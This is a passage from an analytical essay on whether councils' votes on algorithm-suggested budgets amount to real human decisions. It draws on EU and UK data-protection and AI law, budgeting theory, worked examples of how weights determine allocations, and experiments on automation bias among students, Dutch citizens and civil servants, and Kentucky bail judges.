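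Finally, she faces a political risk if the recommendation is public. If the council moves money from roads to libraries and a pothole then injures a cyclist, her opponents can quote the recommendation she rejected. If the council follows the program and the libraries close on Saturdays, she can point to the analysis. Even if the two harms are equally likely, she would take more of the blame for the first. She will therefore propose the amendment only if its expected benefit outweighs that extra blame, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, and a small improvement to the budget may not be worth the risk.

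Councils faced most of these pressures when finance officers drafted budgets by hand, and many drafts surely passed unchanged. But a councillor could ask the officer who wrote the draft why the libraries got €150,000 and expect a reason. An algorithm makes the problem worse because an officer who has only passed on its output may be unable to explain it.

### What a council has that a caseworker lacks

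Defenders of hybrid budgeting reply that a council is much better placed to oversee an algorithm than a lone caseworker, who may have minutes for each file and no colleague who wants to prove her wrong. A council has staff who can check figures, opposition members who gain from exposing a mistake, and public hearings where a librarian can describe her full reading rooms. A councillor can therefore rely on other people to point out errors she misses.

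This is a good reply to critics who treat a budget vote as a larger version of a benefit decision. It works best when a suggestion takes something visible from people organised enough to object. Library users will notice that their branch is going to close on Saturdays. If the program leaves out work that a footbridge, sound today, will need in three years, nobody is likely to attend a hearing about it. Omissions like this are also the ones a council relying on the program is most likely to miss.

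The protections also vary between councils. A small town may have only one finance officer, who also runs the program. A governing party with a secure majority can pass its draft however well the opposition argues, and a hearing has little effect if it comes after the party has settled its position. Green did not study how often councils overcome these obstacles, but his evidence is a reason to check whether a particular council has working scrutiny before counting its vote as a safeguard.

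### Where the law draws the line

European data protection law also has to distinguish hybrid decisions from automated ones. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Adding a human step that is only a formality does not exempt a decision from Article 22. Guidance from European data protection authorities, which Green quotes, requires oversight to be more than "just a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes the same view of decisions that an official has only "rubberstamped".

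Both bodies warn that an official who agrees with the algorithm too often may not be deciding at all. An agency can measure how often a caseworker agrees across thousands of files, but a council passes only one budget a year, so its rate of agreement would mean little for a long time. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, describes good review as "timely, meaningful, and competent", qualities that a council could assess for a single vote.

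In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and passes the score to lenders, who decide whether to grant a loan. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the ruling depended on a factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned that applicants would otherwise lose rights that come with automated decisions, such as the right to information about the logic involved. If the same reasoning applied to budgets, a suggestion that councils adopted almost every time would count as the decision, even if the councils formally voted on it.

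The UK has put a similar idea into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases meet that standard. According to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Erskine-Fox, the rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO began consulting on new guidance on 31 March. The Act makes the quality of human involvement part of the definition, but Erskine-Fox explains that it also replaced a general prohibition on solely automated decisions, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system of safeguards.

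The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the changes would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states then appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records that an EU advisory committee gave its opinion on 18 March 2026, when the text was still a proposal.

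Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits and interpret, disregard or reverse their outputs. Makers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, awareness may not prevent automation bias, since Green cites studies in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

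The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, delaying Articles 14 and 26 without otherwise changing them. The articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly sooner.

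### Which rules reach a budget vote

Article 22, the SCHUFA ruling and the UK test protect individuals from decisions about them. They do not apply when a council votes €150,000 for libraries, because that vote is not a decision about any particular person, even if a librarian later loses her job as a result. But if the council cuts home care and a department lets software choose which households lose their visits, each of those households may be able to invoke them.

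The AI Act covers more than decisions about individuals. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes software that infers how to produce recommendations in its definition of an AI system, and it includes public authorities among the users who have their own duties. The town's program could therefore fall under the Act. But Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and Annex III does not list the making of public budgets. Its entry on democratic processes covers systems meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them, which does not include votes in a council chamber.

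The AI literacy duty in Article 4 may still apply, since it covers systems at every level of risk. Since the 2026 amendments, organisations must take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who use AI on their behalf, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The finance office would have to take such measures for the staff who run the program. It is less clear whether councillors, who are not employees, count as "others". LOTI notes that public bodies in the UK can also face review and transparency duties under other laws. But councils and parliaments mostly have to set the standard for the vote itself in their own rules.

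### When the decision is the politician's own

A practical standard for human approval has to cover what politicians know, how much time they have and what they can change. They need to know what the program's data leave out, who chose its weights and what at least one other allocation would achieve, but they don't need to understand its code. A councillor who suspects that the libraries need more money should be able to find out that the program counts loans but not visits. If nobody at the meeting can tell her, the council cannot properly judge the program's figure for libraries.

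The useful review time runs from the day councillors receive the suggestion to the last day they can propose amendments. If the vote is on 20 December but amendments close on the 8th, councillors can use the last twelve days to prepare for the debate but not to propose changes. Before the deadline, a councillor has to be able to question someone who understands the suggestion and have an alternative costed. However able its members are, a council fails this part of the test if it receives the figures on a Friday and closes amendments the following Monday.

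The power to change the figures also has to exist in practice. A council may be legally free to move €50,000 from roads to libraries, but only after the finance office has committed the money by signing the road contracts. It may be free to amend any line as long as the total stays the same, but have no official available to work out the consequences. Councillors should also be able to change the program's weights or stop using it, or they will have to overrule the same suggestion again next year.

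Not every councillor has to meet these conditions for every budget line. Members can specialise, provided that the others hear from them before the vote. A single budget can also contain both real decisions and formalities. In the town's hybrid example, the extra €50,000 for the libraries was clearly the councillors' own decision. But they left the program's figure for youth services unchanged, and if none of them had asked how it was calculated, or had time to find out, that part of the budget was in effect automated.

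## The case that a budget has no correct answer for an algorithm to find

One objection to algorithmic budget suggestions is that dividing a budget is a choice among values, so an algorithm can forecast consequences but has no neutral allocation to recommend. This objection is more basic than the dispute between supporters of hybrid budgeting and critics of empty approval, who both assume that a council with enough time and help could tell a good suggestion from a bad one. On this view, the council has no correct budget to compare a suggestion with.

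In 1940, before algorithms were used in budgeting, the American political scientist V. O. Key asked on what basis a government should give a sum to one activity instead of another. Aaron Wildavsky, later the leading scholar of American budgeting, answered in 1961 that the task of finding such a basis was "impossible to fulfill", as Jones and McCaffery recount in *Aaron Wildavsky, Incrementalism, and Defense Budgeting* (1994). A theory that answered Key's question would have to prescribe what the government ought to do, and people disagree about that. In *Politics of the Budgetary Process*, Wildavsky (1964) argued that any such theory imposes an unstated value system, whereas governments settle the question through votes and veto powers.

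Wildavsky defined efficiency as getting the most benefit from "a specified distribution of shares", so somebody has to decide the shares before anyone can call a budget efficient.

### Why a program cannot learn what a good budget is

*Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* (König and Wenzelburger, 2026) makes a similar argument about machine learning. The article dates from 2020, before chatbots were common, but its main point does not depend on how capable the software is.

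A lender can train a program on past borrowers and test its predictions against the "ground truth" of who repaid and who defaulted. To train a budgeting program the same way, someone would have to label past budgets as good or bad. Citizens who want lower taxes would label them differently from citizens who want more nurses, and König and Wenzelburger argue that in a pluralist democracy nobody can claim to hold the one correct view.

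They add that results are hard to trace to decisions. Robberies may fall because the police got more money or because the economy improved, and voters who dislike the governing party may not notice the drop. Political decisions also seldom repeat closely enough for a program to learn from them. Better data and longer studies could ease some of these difficulties, but they could not determine how much civil liberty a council should give up for fewer robberies.

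König and Wenzelburger argue that because people disagree about results, democracies rely on agreement about procedures. Everyone may take part, contest a decision and try to reverse it later. A society works out which goals to pursue through debates and elections, while an optimising program needs a goal before it can start. König and Wenzelburger therefore call it dangerous to use algorithms to set goals, but they accept using them to choose the means if the goal is clear and stable and similar decisions come up often. Some Danish municipalities, for example, predict where elderly residents will need help and can plan services accordingly.

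Finding the cheapest way to keep a town's roads in repair meets these conditions fairly well. Dividing money between roads and schools does not, because the priorities are what the council has to decide. Many budget questions fall between the two. Almost everyone wants more employment, for instance, but training programmes and tax cuts for employers help different people.

### How the weights determine the budget

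A small calculation shows where the values enter. Suppose a government has €100 million to divide among safety, education, veterans and welfare. Its program looks for the amounts x₁ to x₄, in millions, that make

w₁ ln(x₁) + w₂ ln(x₂) + w₃ ln(x₃) + w₄ ln(x₄)

as large as possible, while the amounts add up to 100. Each w is the weight on a department. The natural logarithm, ln, stands for the benefit of the money. It rises more and more slowly, so an extra million does more for a department with €10 million than for one with €40 million.

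A small extra sum raises the score by about w/x for each million that a department receives. If that figure is higher for safety than for welfare, the program can improve the score by moving money from welfare to safety. It has found the best allocation when w/x is the same everywhere, and this happens when every department's money is proportional to its weight:

xᵢ = 100 × wᵢ ÷ (the sum of all the weights)

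With weights of 0.30, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20, the departments get €30 million, €40 million, €10 million and €20 million. The ratio w/x is then 0.01 for all four, so no transfer can raise the score.

| Department | First weights | Budget (€ million) | Second weights | Budget (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.30 | 30 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Education | 0.40 | 40 | 0.30 | 30 |
| Veterans | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 |
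| Welfare | 0.20 | 20 | 0.40 | 40 |

The second set of weights doubles the welfare budget and cuts safety and education by €10 million each. The evidence about crime, schools and poverty is the same in both cases, and each budget is optimal for its own weights.

Weights can also be chosen to produce a particular budget. If someone takes any budget that gives every department something and uses the departments' shares as the weights, the program will return that budget as the best one. A supplier who calls an allocation "optimal" therefore tells the council very little unless the council knows the weights.

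### Why the benefit formula matters too

Agreeing on the weights would not be enough, because the formula for benefits also contains a judgement. Suppose two departments have equal weights and share €100 million. Each department's achievement equals its effectiveness multiplied by the square root of its money, so it needs four times the money to achieve twice as much. Both start with an effectiveness of 1 and receive €50 million. Evaluators then find that the first department's effectiveness has doubled, so it achieves twice as much as before with any given sum.

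One program treats achievement itself as the benefit, which gives square-root benefits. It maximises

2√x₁ + √x₂

and the best split is now €80 million to €20 million. The first department's share rises from 50 to 80 per cent, because an extra million does equal good in both departments only when the first has four times as much money as the second.

Another program takes the logarithm of each department's achievement. It maximises

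ln(2√x₁) + ln(√x₂) = ln 2 + ½ ln(x₁) + ½ ln(x₂)

Doubling the first department's effectiveness adds only ln 2, a constant that is the same however the government divides the money, so the best split is still €50 million each.

Evaluators might be able to establish from data how achievement grows with money, but not which program is right. The square-root version counts every unit of achievement equally, whichever department it occurs in. The logarithmic version counts proportional improvements equally, so a department that already achieves a lot has no special claim to more money. Choosing between them means deciding how much to value total achievement and how much to value balance between services.

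Moving from an equal split to 80/20 raises combined achievement by only about 5 per cent but cuts the second department's budget by 60 per cent. A councillor who saw only the higher score might not realise how much the government had taken from one service to get it.

### What a program learns from past budgets

A programmer could avoid choosing weights by inferring them from what earlier governments spent. If last year's budget gave four departments €30 million, €40 million, €10 million and €20 million, the logarithmic formula implies weights of 0.30, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20. If €105 million is available this year, the program will suggest giving every department 5 per cent more.

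Wildavsky described something similar among people in his account of incremental budgeting, in which officials and legislators treat most of last year's budget as a settled base and argue about small changes to it. Departments expect to keep their base and to receive a "fair share" of any increase. Jones and McCaffery explain that US congressional subcommittees paid special attention to the increases and decreases, so they did not have to renegotiate basic policy every year.

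Wildavsky thought incremental budgeting worked better than critics supposed, because nobody could compare every programme with every other, and reopening all the old disputes at once would have made agreement harder. Fast software can do much of the calculation, but it does not settle the disputes. Wildavsky also saw no "special magic in the status quo", which he thought might owe as much to inertia and ignorance as to experience.

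Past shares are therefore a poor measure of need. The officials Wildavsky studied believed that winning money took active supporters, the confidence of other officials and a good strategy, as well as good work. A program trained on their budgets would reproduce the results of that bargaining as if they showed what the public values. A department that got little money because it had no organised supporters would get a low weight every year. A new service would have no past budgets for the program to learn from.

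The history may also mix periods with different politics. American budgeting fitted Wildavsky's original account best from the late 1940s to the late 1960s, when there was broad agreement about what government should do. His later books describe how that agreement broke down and budgets became late and bitterly contested. A program that averages over both periods may have weights that don't match the priorities of either.

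Learning from other governments raises the same problem. In late 2022, Albuquerque, New Mexico, tested software from the company ResourceX for "priority-based budgeting", in which a city scores each programme by how well it serves the city's goals. The software used more than ten years of municipal data to predict programmes' costs and scores for three departments. A ResourceX-sponsored article from ICMA, an association of local government managers, reports about 85 per cent accuracy in a large public safety department but does not define accuracy. If it means agreement with the scores that people would have given, the result shows that the software can imitate their judgement, but not that the judgement was sound. ResourceX itself points out that Albuquerque and Duluth, Minnesota, score programmes differently because they define a safe community differently, and more data would not show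 either definition to be wrong.

### What researchers have asked algorithms to optimise

Valle-Cruz, Fernandez-Cortez and Gil-Garcia (2022) tried to derive spending priorities from World Bank data on 217 countries from 1960 to 2019. They looked for ways to direct public spending towards higher GDP, lower inflation and less income inequality, according to *Exploring the Potential of AI in Government Decision-Making* (2022), a summary of the study from Gil-Garcia's university, UAlbany. The OECD cited the work but did not find a government that used it.

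They combined a multilayer computer model with a multi-objective genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm starts with many candidate allocations, scores them, mixes and slightly alters the best ones, and repeats this over many rounds. With several objectives, it typically produces a set of allocations in which doing better on one objective, such as inflation, means doing worse on another, such as growth or inequality. Producing this set doesn't require weighting the objectives, but a government would need some view of how important each one is to pick an allocation from it.

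According to the study, the three kinds of expenditure that could do most for GDP were public spending, agriculture and subsidies. The broader priorities were improving public debt, fostering education and saving, investing in agriculture, and addressing population growth and public health. Gil-Garcia told UAlbany that the results agreed with earlier statistical research, which is some reassurance about the method. But a finance minister could not turn such a list into a budget, particularly because "public spending" does not specify how to divide the money.

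Gil-Garcia also said the team had learned that an efficient budget depends on policies that improve GDP, inequality and inflation. But the researchers chose those three goals at the start, so their results could not show that they were the right ones. In the model, a veterans' home would count only through its effect on those three indicators. The researchers' more modest claim, that their method can give officials simulations and new ideas, is easier to defend.

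A follow-up by Valle-Cruz et al. examined Mexico from 1990 to 2020 and added official data on poverty. It again recommended investing in agriculture and health, but it listed fighting poverty first and also included industry and research. The list may have changed because Mexico's needs differ from the world's, but the decision to measure poverty may also have affected it.

Nonato, Moreira and Prata (2026) took a similar approach to Brazil's federal budget and disclosed the weights. Their score adds economic growth and subtracts inflation and inequality, weighting each equally. They measure all three in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each indicator has varied in the past. A typical swing in inflation therefore counts as much as a typical swing in inequality. Even equal weights, which the researchers use only as a baseline, thus set a trade-off between the two that depends on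 how much each has varied in Brazil's past.

The resulting allocation gave more to culture and agriculture than in the past, and less to health and social security. A Brazilian legislator could object that people want hospitals for reasons other than growth, inflation and inequality. The model also linked each year's spending only to the same year's results, so it left out the effects of schooling later in pupils' lives.

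The predictions were weak as well. Nonato and colleagues had only 24 years of data, from which they generated 1,048 artificial records. The model explained about 97 per cent of the variation in the three indicators when they tested it on a mixture of real and artificial records. On real years that it had not trained on, it did worse overall than guessing the average, and only its predictions of inequality held up. They sensibly recommend the method for comparing scenarios, not for telling governments what to spend.

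### Why a suggestion can still be useful

Supporters of algorithmic suggestions can accept that no budget is correct and still want one calculated. Politicians could decide how much weight each goal gets, and the program would then calculate a budget from those priorities. The objection refutes a supplier's claim to have found the right budget, but a council could still use the program to help it pursue goals it has chosen.

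How much the program helps a council depends on the formula. In the logarithmic example, each department's weight is its share of the money, so a council that votes on the weights has already voted on the budget. A formula that includes measured effects gives the program more to calculate, but makes the weights harder to understand. Under the square-root formula, if two departments are equally effective and one has twice the weight of the other, it gets four times the money. Councillors who meant only that safety matters twice as much as parks might not expect that.

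Letting politicians change the figures and see the simulated effects may therefore work better. Nonato (2024) built an interactive platform on which public managers adjust spending and see how the indicators respond in a simulation. A user can settle on an allocation without stating a general rate of exchange between health and growth. The simulated effects still have to be reliable, and the Brazilian tests give little reason to expect that for a whole national budget.

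Another reply is that some spending, such as paying the same invoice twice, is wasteful whatever one's values. The OECD reports that finance ministries already use data analysis to look for unnecessary costs and to target spending better. Indonesia's system for monitoring local governments' finances, for example, includes a fraud check based on Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many kinds of real figures. A program might also find an allocation that would achieve more of every goal the council cares about. The council would then have a good reason to change its budget, even if its members disagreed about which goal mattered most.

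People often call spending wasteful because they overlook someone else's goal. Jones and McCaffery mention military projects that American politicians supported to protect local jobs. An analyst who counts only military strength will see waste, while a legislator from the district may see the jobs as the purpose. Wildavsky defended some slack in budgets because it leaves room for ingenuity and innovation. An algorithm can reliably identify waste only after people have agreed on what the money is for, and they can agree more easily about a duplicate invoice than about a half-empty rural school.

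The most promising reply is that explicit weights are easier to debate than implicit ones. Every budget has priorities, but residents may have to work them out from several hundred pages of figures. If the council publishes its weights, a veteran can ask why services for veterans have a weight of 0.10, and the opposition can publish its own weights with the budget they produce. A chatbot's draft budget comes without weights, so even a partisan slant could be hard to see.

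Stating priorities openly can, however, make a budget harder to agree on. Councillors can agree to spend €30 million on safety for different reasons, one because she fears crime and another because he wants to save jobs at the fire station. If they first had to agree on how much safety matters compared with education, they might never reach a budget. Wildavsky's incremental budgeting worked partly because it let people agree on amounts without resolving such questions.

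Politicians could also choose the budget first and then find weights that justify it, since almost any budget is optimal under some set of weights. König and Wenzelburger cite a case in Milan, where political actors interfered with a data dashboard to make the city look good before the Expo 2015 world fair. A council could make it harder to fit the weights to a chosen budget by voting on them before anyone runs the program. It could also ask to see the budgets that several sets of weights produce, although whoever picks the sets would then control which budgets the council sees.

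## Whether decision-makers defer to algorithmic advice

A council's vote adds something to an algorithm's suggestion only if councillors will depart from the suggestion when they have reason to. Green doubted that officials do this reliably, while supporters of hybrid budgeting assume that politicians will. Researchers have tested related questions on students, citizens, civil servants and judges, and their results seem to conflict. This is partly because deference can mean either following a machine against plain evidence or deciding differently because a recommendation exists.

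### The flight simulator experiments

The idea of automation bias comes largely from cockpit research. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared the errors people made in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment.

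Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the correct button. There were 100 events over eight sessions. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

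The aid gave no prompt for six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Oddly, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

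The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others, because its good prompts helped more than its failures hurt. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid did better, but in the NASA figures they did better only on the events where the aid failed. A budgeting program might similarly improve most lines of a budget and worsen the few that its data don't cover, such as the town's footbridge.

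Skitka also tested whether a second person would catch the errors. In a similar experiment, 144 students worked either alone or with a "co-pilot" who shared the monitoring and also did multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. This suggests that having many members may not be enough to protect a council from such errors, although a council has an opposition, while the students in each pair shared the same goal.

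Councillors also have days or weeks to respond, and they do not have to operate a joystick at the same time. The experiment shows how people monitor a machine when they are busy, and those conditions are closer to the last ten days before a budget vote than to the months before it.

### The Dutch teacher experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested automation bias on a decision that public bodies make. They asked Dutch participants to act as members of a secondary school's board, on which parents and other lay people can sit. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. The case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good reputation, inspired the task.

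Participants saw a table that gave a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well the teacher would perform. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

By design, the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, and in some versions she had the best. A participant who dropped her had therefore followed the score against the other evidence.

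Comparing the algorithm with consultants improved on earlier experiments about risk scores in American courts. Those experiments had compared algorithmic advice with no advice, so they could not separate trust in algorithms from trust in any number that seems to come from an expert.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
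| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people in every group overrode the score and dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Citizens followed the algorithm's advice about as often as the consultants' advice, at 11.1 and 10.5 per cent in the two studies combined. These samples rule out a large difference, but the results are compatible with the algorithm's label raising the rate from 10.5 to about 15 per cent or lowering it to about 8. Civil servants followed the algorithm's advice significantly less often than the consultants' advice.

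### Selective adherence and the childcare benefits scandal

The second and third studies also tested selective adherence. Some participants saw the lowest-scoring teacher with the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, and others saw her with a typical Dutch surname. The researchers analysed the answers of participants of Dutch descent (792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants). The table shows how many of them dropped her.

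| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Citizens dropped the low-scoring teacher 12.3 per cent of the time when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one, counting human and algorithmic advice together. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people are more likely to follow advice that fits a stereotype, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm.

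The evidence about algorithms is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The gap has a p-value of 0.042 on a test that looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, but 0.083 on the usual two-sided test. Most of the gap comes from the consultants' group, and it was only one percentage point in the algorithm group. The researchers could not establish that the two sources differed, so the study does not show that algorithms reduce the bias either. They had predicted that an algorithm would worsen the bias by making prejudice seem objective, but they found no sign of that.

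The civil servants did the opposite of the citizens and were more lenient towards the teacher with the Moroccan surname. They were surveyed in February 2021, the month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to flag risky claims. Officials then checked the flagged claims by hand and wrongly accused many families of fraud, mostly families with dual nationality. They demanded repayments that sometimes reached tens of thousands of euros. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

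Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants warier of both algorithms and discrimination. One result supports them. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the civil servants belonged to a panel with links to the government and may have wanted to appear unprejudiced. Nobody had run the experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of being a civil servant.

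The scandal itself is also evidence. Officials checked every flagged claim, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. People who override a score in an anonymous survey may behave differently at work, where they have a backlog of files and a manager who expects results.

### What a school board can show about a council

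A school board is more like a council than a cockpit is, because its lay members make decisions for the public. The Dutch results are therefore good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that people follow a number because a computer produced it.

The Dutch experiments don't show that councillors would notice a fault in a suggested budget. Participants saw the conflicting evidence beside the score, in the same small table, but nothing in a suggested budget would point councillors to a footbridge that had been left out. The experiments could not detect failures to notice what a system leaves out, which were common in the flight simulator.

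It is also unclear whether the mistake in the Dutch task was to follow the scores or to ignore them. About nine in ten participants ignored them, despite reading that they were 95 per cent accurate. Someone who believed that figure might reasonably have followed the score. The experiments measure how people weigh a score against a colleague's written opinion, but not which deserved more weight.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the contrast with aviation to experience. Pilots had used reliable automation for years, whereas only 21 per cent of the citizens in the algorithm groups knew that public bodies used algorithms. They expect deference to grow if officials get used to systems that usually work. If they are right, results from 2020 may understate how readily people would follow an algorithm now.

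### What a recommendation did to Kentucky's judges

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 real decisions on bail, the conditions on which a judge releases an arrested person before trial. In March 2011, Kentucky adopted a new checklist that scored each person's risk of missing court or being arrested again. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A court officer described the case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level. The judge then decided within minutes whether to demand money for the person's release.

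In June 2011 a new state law added recommendations to a system that had only predicted risk. It recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. The law did not change how the score worked, so Albright could study the effect of the recommendation by itself. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

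Before the law, judges released 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half.

Albright then looked at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision than those just above it. The recommendation could not explain the whole gap, because a gap of 6.5 points already existed before the law, due partly to judges reacting to the word "high". The gap grew by 6.2 points, or about 40 per cent of the 16 per cent rate of lenient decisions for defendants with a score of 14.

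The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimated they had already done in about 80 per cent of cases. After correcting for this requirement, she concluded that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. From a base of 16 in every hundred, that means about five or six more people released without money bail.

### How a recommendation can change the cost of a decision

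If the recommendation had worked only by telling judges about risk, it should have changed nothing, because they already had the risk level. Albright proposes that it changed what a mistake would cost them. In her model, a judge wants to avoid blame, and demands money when

P(misconduct) × blame for misconduct > P(detention) × blame for detention

The left side is the expected harm from releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The right side is the expected harm from demanding money from someone who cannot pay and stays in jail.

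Suppose a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct if released, for which the judge would receive 6 units of blame, and a 50 per cent chance of detention if the judge sets money bail, for which the judge would receive 2 units. The expected blame is 1.2 units for release and 1 unit for money bail, so the judge sets bail. If the legislature then recommends release, the judge can point to the law, and the blame for misconduct falls to 4 units. The expected blame for release is now 0.8 units, so the judge releases the defendant, even though the chance of misconduct is the same. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature.

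The data fit this explanation, but they also fit others, and nobody measured blame directly. Judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes or to avoid the small effort of stating a reason.

The judges were not simply deferring to an algorithm. Legislators decided that a score of 13 should mean release, because they wanted fewer people in jail. Albright calculates that a rule based on the same predictions but matching what judges were already doing would have recommended release only for scores below 4. Judges also often departed from the recommendation. Where the law recommended release without money bail, the share of cases in which they granted it rose by 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, so they still demanded money in more than half.

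Other research on American courts found small or temporary effects. In a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that risk assessment had little to no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Stevenson (2018), as summarised by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found that releases in Kentucky rose after the 2011 law but that the increase almost disappeared within a few years. These findings are compatible with Albright's, because she measured only the first bail decision, and only until June 2013. But they suggest that recommendations may lose some influence as people get used to them, the opposite of what the Dutch researchers expect.

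More deference would sometimes improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They could measure this because bail has a narrow purpose and researchers can count missed court dates and new arrests. There is no comparable measure for a council that overrides a suggested budget.

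### Whether fear of blame would move politicians

Kentucky elects its district judges, and Albright mentions losing a future election as one possible consequence of going against a recommendation. These judges therefore have more in common with councillors than students or civil servants do. Her results lend some support to the worry that councillors will be afraid to depart from a public recommendation.

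The protection may be weaker for a council, though. Kentucky's judges could say that the recommendation came from the legislature and that they had no control over it. A council that buys a program and sets its weights can't say that. It could if a national finance ministry imposed the program, or if councillors had voted for the purchase so long ago that nobody remembered the vote.

The mistakes of judges and councillors also differ in how visible they are. The public hears about a released defendant who commits a crime, but nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. In budgeting, people can see both potholes and closed libraries. Councillors face uneven blame mainly when one of the harms is far in the future, as when they have to choose between opening the library on Saturdays and maintaining a footbridge that is still sound. An algorithm's suggestion to pay for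 the footbridge might then protect a councillor who already wanted to fund it but feared blame from library users.

Politicians can also gain from defying advice. A councillor who saves a library from cuts an algorithm suggested can campaign on it, whereas a judge seldom wins praise for ignoring a checklist. If politicians decide based on blame and credit, they will probably follow suggestions that give them cover for unpopular choices they already favour, and publicly reject others. This would look like selective adherence, even if no councillor had misjudged the evidence.

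Responsibility can make people more careful as well as more timid. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in a simulator and found that making some of them formally accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. The researchers found this correlation afterwards, and it may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. If the link is real, it matters what a politician expects to answer for. One who will have to defend the state of the libraries has more reason to check the figures than one who will only have to show that she followed the recommendation.

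### What officials report about their own practice

Interview evidence is more reassuring. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed street-level bureaucrats (officials who deal directly with the public) about the algorithmic tools they use at work. She asked whether they ignored the tools, deferred to them or combined them with their own judgement, which she calls "artificing". Combining was the most common, followed by ignoring, and deference was rare.

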